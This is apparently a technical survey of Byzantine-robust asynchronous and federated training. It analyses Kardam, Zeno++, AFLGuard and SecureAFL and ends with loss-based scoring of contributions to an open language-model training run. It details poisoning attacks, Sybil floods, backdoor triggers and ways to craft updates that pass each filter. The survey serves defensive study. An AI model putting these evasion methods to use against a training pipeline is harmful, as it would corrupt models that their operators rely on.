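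A limit on the Byzantine share of all updates so far still allows bursts. If the limit is 40%, an attacker that stays quiet for the first 3,000 updates can then send 2,000 in a row. Dahan and Levy say that concentrated Byzantine updates can seriously harm training by delaying honest ones. For simplicity, they spaced the Byzantine updates evenly in their experiments, which therefore do not measure this effect.

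A worker can lie about how late its gradient is if the server relies on what workers declare. In the protocol of Damaskinos and colleagues, each worker states which version of the model it used, and the server gives late gradients less weight. Suppose the weight is 1/(1+τ), where τ is the number of steps by which the gradient is late. A gradient that is 99 steps late should get a weight of 1%, but it gets full weight if the worker claims it is fresh. The server can instead keep its own record of which model it last sent to each worker, but it still cannot check that the worker used that model.

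### Honest gradients that look like attacks

Suppose the loss is x²/2 and an honest worker receives x = 2, so it computes the gradient 2. By the time it reports, the model has overshot the minimum and is at x = −1, where the gradient is −1. The late gradient has the wrong sign and twice the magnitude of the current one. A Byzantine worker that multiplied the current gradient by −2 would send the same number.

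To distinguish the late gradient from the attack, the server would have to know how much the true gradient changed between the two models. Smoothness gives only an upper limit on this change, L times the distance between the models. In this example L = 1 and the distance is 3, so the limit is 3, and both the late gradient and the attack fall within it.

Damaskinos and colleagues point out that a better comparison requires the curvature of the loss, which is a table of d² numbers for a model with d parameters. The digit-recognition network that Otsuka and colleagues used in their experiments is small by current standards, with 66,230 parameters, but its table would have more than four billion entries. The server would also have to collect gradients from several workers before each step, which would remove the main advantage of asynchronous training.

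When a dishonest worker floods the server with gradients, honest gradients become more out of date and harder to distinguish from dishonest ones. A server strict enough to stop the attack may then reject honest workers' gradients as well.

### Named and anonymous workers

Damaskinos and colleagues assume that the server knows which worker sent each gradient but not which workers are honest. The server can then count each worker's gradients, limit them or compare them with that worker's earlier ones. Xie and colleagues also allow anonymous workers, for whom the server cannot keep individual records. Their method doesn't need these records because it judges every gradient using trusted data.

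Names are of little use if workers can fake them. Xie and colleagues argue that a worker free to behave arbitrarily can also send gradients under another worker's name. A synchronous server can partly counter this by discarding all gradients sent under any name that appears more than once in a round. An asynchronous server cannot, because fast honest workers also report repeatedly. A Byzantine worker can use an honest worker's name to exhaust that worker's quota or spoil its record.

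Digital signatures can stop workers from using each other's names, but they do not stop one machine from registering under many names (a Sybil attack). Even if the server accepts at most one gradient per second from each name, a machine with 90 names can send 90 gradients per second, as in the last row of the table. Theorems about per-worker limits do not cover this case, because they require Byzantine workers to be a minority, and here 90 of the 99 registered workers are Byzantine.

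Per-worker limits protect the server only if an attacker cannot obtain many worker identities. The operator of a data centre can assign these identities, but *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* notes that the operator of an open network generally has little control over the workers.

### The attacks used in experiments

Four attacks recur in experiments on asynchronous methods. In the table, g is the gradient the Byzantine worker would have sent if it were honest.

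| Attack | What the Byzantine worker sends |
|---|---|
| Sign flipping (negative gradient) | −c·g |
| Random disturbance | g plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.2‖g‖ in each coordinate |
| "A Little Is Enough" | in each coordinate, the mean of the honest gradients minus z standard deviations |
| "Fall of Empires" | −ε times the mean of the honest gradients |

Some experiments add label flipping, in which the worker computes a real gradient on wrongly labelled data, for example with each digit y relabelled as 9−y.

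Random disturbance adds noise with a total length of about 0.2·√d·‖g‖ in d coordinates, which for 66,230 parameters is 51 times the length of the gradient. But the noise has no preferred direction, so it resembles an accidental fault more than a planned attack.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg introduced the opposite approach in *A Little Is Enough* (2019). Their attack makes small changes to many parameters at once, and it evaded all the defences that existed at the time. In the version used for asynchronous training, the size of the shift is

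z = Φ⁻¹((n − ⌊n/2 + 1⌋)/(n − f))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. With 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, a majority is 11. The attackers therefore want six of the 15 honest workers to lie even further from the mean than they do, on the same side. At z = 0.253, 40% of a normal distribution lies further out, which is six in 15. Over all coordinates together, the Byzantine vector is only about a quarter as far from the honest mean as a typical honest gradient, so a rule that looks for outliers has no reason to reject it.

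Attacks with the same name can differ greatly in strength. For "Fall of Empires", *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* and Otsuka and colleagues use ε = 6, while Dahan and Levy use ε = 0.1. If a third of updates are Byzantine and the server has no defence, ε = 6 makes the average update 2/3 − 6/3 = −1.33 times the true gradient, so the model moves in a direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.1, the average is 0.63 times the true gradient, and training only slows down. The smaller value is mainly a threat to rules such as Krum, which may select the Byzantine vector. For sign flipping, most of these papers use a factor of c = 10, but Dahan and Levy only reverse the sign.

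"A Little Is Enough" and "Fall of Empires" need the honest workers' gradients, which real attackers can rarely see. If all workers draw from the same data, however, Byzantine workers can estimate the mean and standard deviation of those gradients from gradients they compute themselves.

Both attacks were designed for synchronous training, where the attacker uses the honest gradients of the current round. For asynchronous training, *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* replaces these with the last gradient each honest worker sent. Dahan and Levy also weight each worker by its number of updates when computing the mean and standard deviation, and base z on the number of updates instead of the number of workers.

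These last gradients come from different versions of the model, so their standard deviation reflects lateness as well as sampling noise. A flood could therefore allow "A Little Is Enough" to use a larger shift by making the honest gradients older. Otsuka and colleagues did not test this combination. Their floods consisted of fixed or random vectors, and when they tested the four attacks in the table, only every third update was Byzantine.

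## Can the server judge a gradient by comparing it with earlier ones?

A server with no data of its own can check whether a new gradient fits the ones it has already accepted. Kardam (Damaskinos et al., 2018) relies on this check. It passes each arriving gradient through two filters, shrinks it according to its delay and applies it immediately, so the server never has to collect a group of gradients. In several later tests, however, the filters rejected most honest gradients, and the published proof does not show that training reaches a stationary point.

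### The Lipschitz filter

The first filter relies on the smoothness constant L, the limit on how fast the true gradient can change. The server does not know L, so Kardam estimates it from the workers. Each worker p takes its last two gradients and the models it computed them on, and forms the ratio

K_p = ‖g_p − g_p,prev‖ / ‖x_p − x_p,prev‖

When a new gradient g arrives, the server forms a similar ratio from the last gradient it accepted and the last step the model took:

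K_new = ‖g − g_last‖ / ‖x(t) − x(t−1)‖

The gradient passes if K_new is no larger than the (n−f)/n quantile of the workers' ratios. With 11 workers and f = 3, this threshold is the eighth smallest ratio. Byzantine workers can lie about their ratios but cannot push the threshold outside the range of the honest ones. In this example, it is the fifth smallest of the eight honest ratios if all three Byzantine workers report tiny values, and the largest honest ratio if they report huge ones. The filter needs on the order of d + n operations per gradient, little more than the update itself.

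With the loss x²/2 again and no noise, every honest worker has a ratio of exactly 1, so the threshold is 1. Suppose the server has just used the gradient 2.0 to move the model from 2.0 to 1.8.

| Arriving gradient | Value | K_new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, computed at 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 | accepted |
| Byzantine, −10 times the honest gradient | −18 | 100 | rejected |
| Honest but late, computed at 3.0 | 3.0 | 5 | rejected |
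| Byzantine copy of the last accepted gradient | 2.0 | 0 | accepted |

The filter blocks crude attacks, but also honest workers whose gradients arrive late. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that it will remove some workers only because they are faster or slower than the rest. A copy of the last gradient always passes, even if it no longer points in a useful direction.

Sampling noise makes an honest gradient more likely to fail the test. If each gradient has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, two honest gradients typically differ by about 0.7 from noise alone. Dividing this by the last step of 0.2 gives a ratio of 3.5. Noise also raises the workers' own ratios, but usually by less, because a worker's last two models tend to be several steps apart, so the same noise is divided by a longer distance.

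*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) has workers use the Lipschitz filter to check models from servers that may be Byzantine. It adds a second filter on the distance between successive models, because a server can craft a model that passes the Lipschitz filter but is arbitrarily far from the correct ones.

The filter rejects some honest gradients even without an attack. If all 11 workers are honest, it keeps only the 8/11 (73%) of gradients that fall below the quantile. If three workers are Byzantine and keep their ratios tiny, they take three of the eight places below the threshold, so only five of the eight honest workers pass. Damaskinos and colleagues therefore state that the "slowdown", the ratio of useful to delivered updates, lies between (n−2f)/(n−f) = 5/8 and (n−f)/n = 8/11. However, their definition counts Byzantine updates as delivered, which would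 make the lower figure 5/11; 5/8 is the share of honest updates that pass. Both bounds also assume that every worker reports equally often and that K_new is distributed like the workers' own ratios, which the noise example contradicts.

### The frequency filter

A Byzantine worker could send the server many copies of the last gradient, and all would pass the Lipschitz filter. Kardam therefore also limits how often workers can contribute, as the impossibility theorem requires. The server lists the senders of the last 2f accepted gradients and adds the sender of the new one. If any f workers together appear more than f times in this list of 2f+1 names, the server rejects the new gradient. For f = 3, the list has seven names and the three Byzantine workers can account for at most three of them, so at least four of any seven successive accepted gradients come from honest workers.

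The rule requires all seven gradients to come from different workers. If one worker appeared twice among the seven names, that worker and any two others on the list would account for at least four names, and the limit is three. A worker whose gradient the server has just accepted therefore has to wait until the server has accepted six from others. This is much stricter than the aim Damaskinos and colleagues describe, which is to limit a single worker to f successive gradients.

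This removes much of the benefit of asynchronous training when many workers are slow. Suppose all 11 workers are honest, but five need one second per gradient and six need 100 seconds. At least two of every seven accepted gradients must come from slow workers, which together deliver only six gradients in 100 seconds. The server can therefore accept at most 21 gradients in that time, compared with 506 for plain asynchronous SGD and 11 for a synchronous server.

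In a footnote, Damaskinos and colleagues say it is an open problem how far the filter is "too harsh for asynchronous schemes". They note that the filter can lead to "a randomly shuffled round-robin schedule", in which workers take turns in a random order.

### Dampening late gradients

Kardam multiplies each accepted gradient by a factor Λ(τ), where τ is the gradient's delay. The factor equals 1 for a fresh gradient (τ = 0) and falls as the delay grows. The server can use any strictly decreasing function for Λ, and the paper tests three.

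| Delay τ | 1/(1+τ) | e^(−0.2τ) | e^(−0.5τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | practically 0 |

The convergence-rate theorem uses a step size that cancels the dampening whenever the server applies one gradient at a time. This step size contains the factor M/ΣΛ, where M is the number of gradients in a step and ΣΛ is the sum of their dampening factors. For M = 1 the factor is 1/Λ(τ), so with Λ(τ) = 1/(1+τ), a gradient with a delay of 12 is divided by 13 and then multiplied by 13. In the theorem, dampening has an effect only when the server collects several gradients per step, where it gives fresher gradients more weight than older ones.

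### What the proof establishes

The proof assumes n > 3f+1, so f = 3 requires at least 11 workers. σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, so the total variance of a gradient is dσ². The proof also assumes that, far from the origin, a step against the true gradient leads back towards the origin.

At least one of any f+1 successive accepted gradients is honest. The Lipschitz filter limits how much each accepted gradient can differ from the one before. Every accepted gradient is therefore separated from a recent honest one by at most f such differences, so accepted gradients cannot grow much faster than honest ones as the model moves away from the origin. Léon Bottou's 1998 argument then gives a distance D such that, with probability one, the model eventually stays within D of the origin.

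**The correct cone.** The same chain limits the direction of the accepted gradients. Damaskinos and colleagues show that, once the steps are small enough, the mean accepted gradient differs from the true gradient by little more than σ√d. It therefore lies within an angle α of the true gradient, where

sin α ≈ σ√d / ‖∇f(x)‖

Suppose the model has 10,000 parameters and σ = 0.01, so σ√d = 1. If the true gradient has length 2, the angle is at most about 30 degrees. If the length is 1.1, that limit rises to about 65 degrees. Below length 1, the formula gives no limit, and the average step may increase the loss.

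**The ergodic bound.** The last part bounds the average squared gradient norm over T steps by a quantity of order

μmax/√(TbM) + χμmax/T + dσ² + 2DLσ√d + L²D²

where b is the number of samples per gradient, μmax is the largest value of M/ΣΛ during training, and χ is an upper limit on τ·Λ(τ). (The paper writes K for L.) The first two terms shrink as training goes on if μmax stays bounded. The last three do not, and they add up to (σ√d + LD)².

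This error floor is so high that the bound guarantees almost nothing. If the minimum is at the origin, smoothness alone ensures that every model within distance D of the origin has a squared gradient norm of at most L²D², even without training. If the minimum is elsewhere within that distance, the figure is at most 4L²D². For M = 1 and Λ(τ) = 1/(1+τ), μmax is one more than the largest delay, so the bound also gets worse without limit as delays grow, although the paper allows unbounded delays. Dahan and Levy contrast the rates of earlier methods, including Kardam, with their own, which does not depend on d and keeps improving with T despite Byzantine workers.

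In the abstract of the Kardam paper, Damaskinos and colleagues claim almost-sure convergence, which their definition of Byzantine resilience requires. Their proof establishes only almost-sure confinement, which is weaker, and guarantees a useful direction only while the gradient is longer than σ√d. They argue that this requirement is not harsh because any non-trivial gradient is naturally longer than its noise. That may be reasonable early in training, but near a stationary point the gradient shrinks to zero and the noise does not, so the condition eventually fails. Larger samples reduce σ, which lets the model get closer to the stationary point before the guarantee ends.

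The argument behind both confinement and the cone also has a gap. The proof assumes that two successive accepted gradients differ by at most L times the length of the step between them, a bound that goes to zero as the steps shrink. But L limits how fast the true gradient changes, and two honest gradients computed on different samples differ by about σ√(2d), however short the step is. If the filter's threshold stayed near L, it would eventually reject almost every honest gradient. If noise raises the threshold, honest gradients can pass, but the inequality in the proof no longer holds.

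### The original experiments

Damaskinos and colleagues write that nobody can test all possible attacks, so they rely on the proof to establish resilience and use experiments mainly to measure Kardam's overhead. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of colour images in 100 classes, with 10 workers and f = 3, although the theorem requires at least 11 workers for that f. In most runs, every worker was honest.

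The first runs used simulated delays that averaged 12 steps, with a standard deviation of 4. Without dampening, training diverged. Training converged faster with e^(−0.2τ) than with 1/(1+τ), while e^(−0.5τ) slowed training because it gave many gradients almost no weight. When the delays were longer, 1/(1+τ) did better than e^(−0.2τ). The results were similar on EMNIST, a set of 814,255 handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes.

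These results support dampening as a practical technique, but the theory does not explain them. Since different functions gave different results, the runs cannot have used the theorem's step size with one gradient per step. The paper also proves that e^(−ατ) has a better bound than 1/(1+τ) only if α is above 1/e (about 0.37), but the most successful function had α = 0.2.

The share of gradients that the filters rejected stayed within the slowdown theorem's predicted limit of f/n = 30%. With all workers honest, Kardam rejected 27.9% of gradients when it used 1/(1+τ) and 19.6% when it used e^(−0.2τ). The number of accepted gradients it needed did not increase.

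The only attack in the paper is sign flipping, with three of the 10 workers sending −10 times their gradient. Kardam rejected every Byzantine gradient, but a filter that rejected all gradients would have done the same, and the paper does not report how many honest gradients Kardam rejected in that test.

### How many honest gradients does Kardam reject?

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* gives the most detailed count. It repeated the sign-flipping attack on CIFAR-10, a similar set of images in 10 classes, with 3 Byzantine workers out of 30, and ran Kardam with three assumed values of f.

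| Assumed f | Honest gradients rejected by frequency filter | Honest gradients rejected by Lipschitz filter | All honest gradients rejected | All Byzantine gradients rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 41% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| 8 | 28% | 28% | 56.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 | 85% | 4% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

Kardam rejected the two kinds of gradient at the same rate, so its filters did no better than discarding gradients at random, and training did not converge. With f = 14, any 29 successive accepted gradients must come from 29 different workers out of 30, which explains why the frequency filter rejected so many. The theorem allows at most f = 9 with 30 workers, so 14 is too large, but the other two values of f are within the limit.

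One possible reason for the failure is that the filter compares each gradient with the last accepted one, which may be Byzantine. Suppose the server in the earlier example had accepted −20 at x = 2.0. This could happen at the start of training, when there is nothing to compare with, or when noise has raised the threshold. With a step size of 0.1, the model jumps to 4.0. An honest worker then sends 4.0 and gets a ratio of 12, while a second Byzantine worker that also sends −20 gets a ratio of 0, so the filter is more likely to accept the Byzantine gradient than the honest one.

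In the same paper, Kardam converged under random disturbance but lost much of its accuracy, and on a text task it diverged under sign flipping. Kardam took about 1,530 seconds to make 160 passes through the image data, roughly 30% longer than plain asynchronous SGD.

Xie and colleagues found an even higher rejection rate in another test of sign flipping on CIFAR-10, with four or eight Byzantine workers out of 10. Kardam rejected all the Byzantine gradients, as in the original experiment, but also nearly 99% of the honest ones. The model ended up worse than one trained by the server alone on 2,500 images. The theorem allows only two Byzantine workers out of 10, so this test does not contradict it. Kardam's frequency filter ensures that most of any 2f+1 successively accepted gradients are honest. Xie and colleagues blame the poor result on an assumption that this holds for received gradients,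 but Kardam does not make that assumption.

Kardam can also do badly when nobody attacks. Otsuka and colleagues adapted Kardam's original code and trained a network on handwritten digits with 20 workers and f = 5, which is within the theorem's limit. With the best of three step sizes, Kardam reached 70.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 10.5 percentage points between runs, while the other methods reached 98.7% to 99.2%. In these simulations, some honest workers reported up to 15 times as often as others. The frequency filter requires any 11 successive accepted gradients to come from 11 different workers, so it probably discarded many of the fast workers' gradients.

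Some of the evidence is positive. *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Kardam with 50 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in 10 classes. Under sign flipping, Kardam misclassified 18% of test images, compared with 41% for an undefended server. Subtler attacks raised Kardam's error further. The min-max attack, which moves a Byzantine gradient as far as possible from the honest ones without exceeding the largest distance between any two honest gradients, raised it to 62%. An attack adapted to the defence raised it to 90%, which is no better than guessing.

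In this test the server picked a worker at random for each step, so no worker was faster than the others and none could flood the server with gradients. These conditions suit Kardam's frequency filter much better than the uneven worker speeds in the test by Otsuka and colleagues.

### Comparing each worker with its own past

Gao and colleagues' SecureAFL adapts the Lipschitz filter to compare a worker's new gradient with that worker's previous one, instead of the last gradient accepted from any worker. The numerator and denominator of the ratio then refer to the same two models, and another worker's bad gradient cannot become the reference. A gradient passes if its ratio is among the lowest 80% of all ratios so far.

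Whether or not the gradient passes the filter, the server estimates what each of the other n−1 workers would send for the current model. It takes each worker's last gradient and corrects it for the change in the model since then, using an approximation of the curvature built from a few past steps. If the new gradient passes, the server updates the model with the coordinate-wise median of that gradient and the estimates. If the filter rejects it, the server uses the estimates alone.

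On Fashion-MNIST, SecureAFL had an error of 12% without an attack, 13% under sign flipping, 15% under the min-max attack and 18% under the adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, its error was 32% under the min-max attack and 35% under the adaptive attack, compared with 82% and 87% for Kardam.

The method's convergence bound also has an error floor, which includes the noise, the squared error of the estimates and a term that grows with the square of the largest delay. The proof assumes that the estimates are accurate to within a fixed error instead of deriving this from the algorithm. The server must store past models and gradients and compute n−1 estimates for every gradient it receives.

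SecureAFL has no frequency filter, and its list of ratios includes those of rejected gradients. A worker that sends 90% of the updates therefore supplies 90% of the ratios that set the threshold. Much of the protection against such a flood would have to come from the median, which limits the damage by counting each worker only once. Gao and colleagues did not test this, since their simulation chose all workers equally often.

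## How much does a small trusted dataset on the server help?

A server with some clean data of its own can check directly whether a gradient lowers the loss, without comparing it with other gradients. In experiments on handwritten digits, 100 trusted examples kept the error close to what it was without an attack, even when 45% of the workers were Byzantine. The theorems behind these methods give much weaker guarantees, because their bounds count only the updates that the server accepts and the best-tested settings don't meet the theorems' conditions.

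### The acceptance test of Zeno++

Zeno++, the method of Xie and colleagues, estimates how far the loss would fall if the server applied a gradient g. Let f_s be the average loss on a random batch of trusted examples. The score of g is

f_s(x) − f_s(x − ηg) − ρ‖g‖²

The first two terms give the fall in the trusted loss. The third penalises long steps, with strength ρ. The server accepts g if the score is at least −ηε, where ε is a small allowance for noise.

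This score requires a new loss evaluation for every gradient, which Xie and colleagues considered too expensive. For a small step, the fall in loss is close to η⟨v,g⟩, where v is the gradient of f_s and ⟨v,g⟩ is the inner product (multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up). The test becomes

η⟨v,g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −ηε

The server can reuse v for many gradients. It recomputes v in the background, when it is idle or after every k steps, so v may be slightly out of date.

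Before the test, the server rescales g to the length of v, so a Byzantine worker gains nothing by sending a huge vector. Only the direction of g then matters, and the test is equivalent to

cos(angle between v and g) ≥ ρ/η − ε/‖v‖²

Suppose v = (3, 4), which has length 5. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1, the values used in the paper's experiments, the score must be at least −0.01.

| Gradient sent | After rescaling | ⟨v,g⟩ | Score | Result |
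|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, slightly late: (8, 6) | (4, 3) | 24 | 2.35 | accepted |
| Byzantine, −10 times v: (−30, −40) | (−3, −4) | −25 | −2.55 | rejected |
| Honest, very late: (−8, 6) | (−4, 3) | 0 | −0.05 | rejected |

The penalty ρ accounts for curvature, which the inner product ignores. By smoothness, the loss after a step is at most Lη²‖g‖²/2 above the linear estimate. No accepted step can therefore raise the loss on the trusted batch if ρ is at least Lη²/2, ε is zero, and v is fresh. Setting ρ to 0.002 meets the condition on ρ for L up to 0.4.

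The allowance ε matters most when v is short. With the values above, the server accepts every gradient once ‖v‖ falls below about 0.31, even one that points directly opposite to v. The damage per step is limited because rescaling makes these steps short too. In the experiments, changing ε made little difference, while a larger ρ or k slowed training.

### What the Zeno++ theorem guarantees

The test uses only g and v, so it does not depend on who sent g, how many workers are honest or which model the sender used. Zeno++ can therefore allow anonymous workers, any number of Byzantine workers and arbitrarily late gradients. A gradient that is a thousand steps late passes if it is still a descent direction.

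The theorem assumes that the true loss f and the trusted loss f_s are L-smooth and that v is at most k steps old. It also needs three constants:

- V₁ is an upper limit on the squared length of both gradients, ∇f and ∇f_s.
- V₂ > 0 is a lower limit on the squared length of ∇f_s.
- V₃ is an upper limit on E‖∇f_s − ∇f‖², the mismatch between the trusted data and the training data.

Let α be any positive constant, with η < min(1, 1/L) and ρ ≥ α√η·V₁/V₂. After T accepted updates, the average squared gradient norm is at most

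Δ/(α√η·T) + (√η/α)·O(k²V₁ + V₃ + ε)

The first term is the starting gap in the loss, spread over T steps. The second contains the error from an outdated v, unrepresentative trusted data and the allowance ε. With η = 1/(LT), the bound is of order 1/(α√T), which goes to zero as T grows.

This rate is not achievable in practice. The theorem's condition makes ρ/η at least αV₁/(V₂√η), which grows without limit as η shrinks. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so for large T no gradient passes the test, not even v itself. Choosing α small enough to let gradients through makes √η/α at least V₁/(V₂+ε) and the second term at least of order V₁. This removes the benefit, because the theorem already assumes that the squared gradient norm is at most V₁.

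The theorem also gives no guarantee about training time, because T counts only accepted updates. If every worker is Byzantine and the server rejects every update, T stays at zero and the model never changes.

Bounds for related synchronous methods do get worse as the number of honest workers falls. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) weights each worker by how much its gradient lowers the loss on trusted data. The method needs at least one honest worker. The part of its bound that shrinks with training time contains the factor n/h, where h of the n workers are honest. With one honest worker among 100, that part is 100 times as large as when all 100 are honest. The bound also has an error floor, part of which shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of trusted examples. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov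 and Beznosikov, 2026) instead weights workers by the inner product of their gradients with a trusted one. Its bound contains the same factor n/h, and its error floor grows with the squared error of the trusted gradient.

Molodtsov and colleagues also found an error in the proof for Zeno, the synchronous method that Zeno++ is based on. That proof does not account for the new model's dependence on the trusted batch used to choose it. The proof for Zeno++ avoids this problem by bounding the difference between the two gradients directly.

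### AFLGuard compares whole vectors

AFLGuard, introduced by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, also checks the length of a gradient. The server computes its own gradient g_s on the trusted data and accepts a worker's gradient g if

‖g − g_s‖ ≤ φ·‖g_s‖

The tolerance is φ (λ in the paper). The server applies accepted gradients without rescaling them. With g_s = (3, 4) and φ = 1.5, a gradient may be up to 7.5 away from g_s. The honest gradient (8, 6) is 5.4 away and passes, while the Byzantine gradient (−30, −40) is 55 away and fails.

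The theorem assumes that the expected loss is L-smooth and strongly convex, with curvature of at least μ, and that very large gradient noise is rare. All workers and the server must draw from the same distribution, and g_s must be fresh. For η ≤ 2/(μ+L), with high probability and any number of Byzantine workers,

‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ (1−q)^t·‖x(0) − x*‖ + 4ηΓ(1+φ)/q

where

q = 1 − √(1 − 2ημL/(μ+L)) − ηLφ − 8ηΛ(1+φ)

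Γ measures the sampling error of g_s at the best model x*, and Λ measures how fast that error grows away from x*. Both are of order √(d/N), up to logarithmic factors. The first term of the bound is the starting distance, which is multiplied by 1−q at each step. The second is an error floor that falls as the trusted dataset grows.

The bound is useful only if q is positive, which requires φ < 1 and a large trusted dataset, but the experiments used φ = 1.5 or 1.8. Γ and Λ both grow with √d, where d is the number of parameters, although Fang and colleagues remark that the required dataset size does not depend on d. In their linear-regression problem, which has 100 parameters, q is positive only with more than half a million trusted examples, but their test used 100 trusted examples.

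The proof also assumes that the model changes at every step t. A rejected update leaves the model unchanged, so in this theorem, as in the one for Zeno++, t in effect counts only accepted updates.

### Error rates under attack

In the CIFAR-10 test where Kardam rejected nearly all honest gradients, Zeno++ rejected about half of them. The server kept 2,500 of the 50,000 training images as trusted data, and the 10 workers shared the rest. With four Byzantine workers, Zeno++ converged slightly more slowly than undefended training did with no attack. With eight, it converged even more slowly but kept improving.

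Fang and colleagues used far less trusted data, 100 examples for each of six datasets, and made it unrepresentative by taking half the examples from one class. A fifth of the workers were Byzantine, and delays ranged up to 10 steps. The table gives the share of test images that each model misclassified. Fang and colleagues designed the adaptive attack to target AFLGuard.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Zeno++ | AFLGuard |
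|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, no attack | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits, −10 times the gradient | 90% | 9% | 7% |
| Handwritten digits, adaptive attack | 91% | 10% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 26% | 41% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, −10 times the gradient | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 90% | 82% | 36% |

Kardam, which has no trusted data, did no better than an undefended server against these two attacks. The comparison favours AFLGuard somewhat, since Fang and colleagues tuned its tolerance, φ, on another 200 clean examples that did match the workers' data. Tuning is necessary because the server rejected many honest gradients at φ = 0.5 and accepted harmful ones at φ = 5.

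The tests raised the share of Byzantine workers to 45% but did not let those workers flood the server with updates. With φ = 1.5, AFLGuard accepts −0.5·g_s, which points uphill. If every honest worker sends g_s, these vectors reverse the direction of training once they make up more than two-thirds of all updates. With φ = 1.8, attackers can send −0.8·g_s and need only 56% of updates.

Even with trusted data, the server can miss an attack that leaves the ordinary loss almost unchanged. In a backdoor attack, Byzantine workers train the model to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a small pattern. In the main tests, AFLGuard kept the success rate of this attack at or below 4%, and Zeno++ kept it at or below 6%. But when the trusted CIFAR-10 images matched the workers' data, the backdoor worked 95% of the time under Zeno++, even though the model misclassified only 32% of clean images.

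### What do the workers add?

Training on the server's clean data alone gave worse results than AFLGuard and Zeno++ did under attack. When Fang and colleagues trained a model on only their 100 handwritten digits, it misclassified 21% of test images, compared with 7% for AFLGuard. Xie and colleagues got poor results from training on only the 2,500 trusted images, and much better results from Zeno++, even when eight of the 10 workers were Byzantine.

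A rough gradient is enough to tell whether an update would raise or lower the loss, but 100 images are too few to train a good model. The server still needs gradients from the honest workers, whose data is more varied.

### Privacy, cost and unrepresentative data

Federated learning keeps users' data on their own devices, and a trusted dataset on the server can conflict with this. Xie and colleagues suggest getting the data from a third party, or from trusted workers who add noise to it before uploading. Fang and colleagues argue that a company can easily collect 100 examples itself. For a keyboard that predicts the next word, Google could ask its employees for examples. But the examples must be clean, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that AFLGuard may fail if an attacker poisons them.

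The objection is stronger when workers hold different data, because the server may then need a sample that represents all of their data. Molodtsov and colleagues call this requirement unrealistic and say it undermines the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) presents Catalyst, an asynchronous method that needs no dataset on the server, but it requires an honest majority, with at least 2f+1 workers to tolerate f Byzantine ones.

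Fang and colleagues measured the effect of unrepresentative data by changing the share of trusted examples that came from a single class. With 10 classes, a share of 10% matches the workers' data. These are the error rates without any attack:

| Share from one class | Digits, Zeno++ | Digits, AFLGuard | CIFAR-10, Zeno++ | CIFAR-10, AFLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 32% | 24% |
| 50% | 8% | 6% | 41% | 26% |
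| 80% | 55% | 6% | 68% | 31% |
| 100% | 88% | 11% | 90% | 31% |

Zeno++ fails because honest gradients no longer point in roughly the same direction as v. AFLGuard's wide tolerance probably explains much of its advantage. At φ = 1.8, a gradient perpendicular to g_s passes if it is at most 1.5 times as long as g_s, so the rule acts largely as a limit on length. But on movement data from smartphones, AFLGuard's error under the attack with −10 times the gradient rose from 5% to 42% when all trusted examples came from one activity.

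The trusted dataset adds little computation. In the Zeno++ experiments, the server computed a gradient on 128 trusted images every 10 steps. Ten workers shared those steps, and each gradient they sent also used 128 images, so the server did at most about as much gradient computation as one worker. Refreshing v less often saves computation but weakens the test. On handwritten digits, AFLGuard still resisted the attacks when g_s was up to 200 steps old, while Zeno++ withstood the adaptive attack only up to 80 steps.

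### Harmless but useless updates

An attacker can send gradients that pass the test but don't help training. With the Zeno++ settings above and ‖v‖ = 1, any gradient whose cosine with v is at least −0.08 passes. In a model with a million parameters, the cosine between a random vector and v typically has a magnitude of about 0.001, so almost every random vector passes. Rescaling makes this worse because it turns even a tiny random vector into a full-length step.

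When v is longer than about 2.2, the threshold becomes positive and rejects most random vectors. An attacker that can estimate v from similar data can still pass by sending a vector at about 89 degrees to v. Ignoring curvature, such a step reduces the loss only about 2% as much as a step along v. Honest workers still contribute the same number of gradients per second, but many such steps add noise to the model and make the honest gradients more stale.

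AFLGuard accepts a vector of zeros when its tolerance φ is 1 or more. This vector doesn't move the model, but it uses up a step if training stops after a fixed number of steps. A tolerance below 1, as the theorem requires, would force every accepted gradient to have a positive component in the direction of the server's gradient.

### Scoring strangers' updates in open training runs

Two recent training runs let anyone on the internet contribute to a language model and scored each contribution by how much it reduced the model's loss. The scoring system, Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) used it to train Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*.

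A machine called a validator does the scoring. It measures the loss on a random batch of training data before and after applying a participant's update u:

L(x) − L(x − b·u)

This is the Zeno score without the penalty on the update's length. The factor b is smaller than the actual step size because a single update is noisier than the average of many. The raw scores varied greatly from round to round, but the ranking of participants was more consistent, so the validator keeps a running rating for each participant, like those used in multiplayer games.

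Participants can see one another's updates, which would let them earn tokens by copying. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant its own data in every round. An honest participant's update should lower the loss more on the assigned data than on other data, while a copied update should not.

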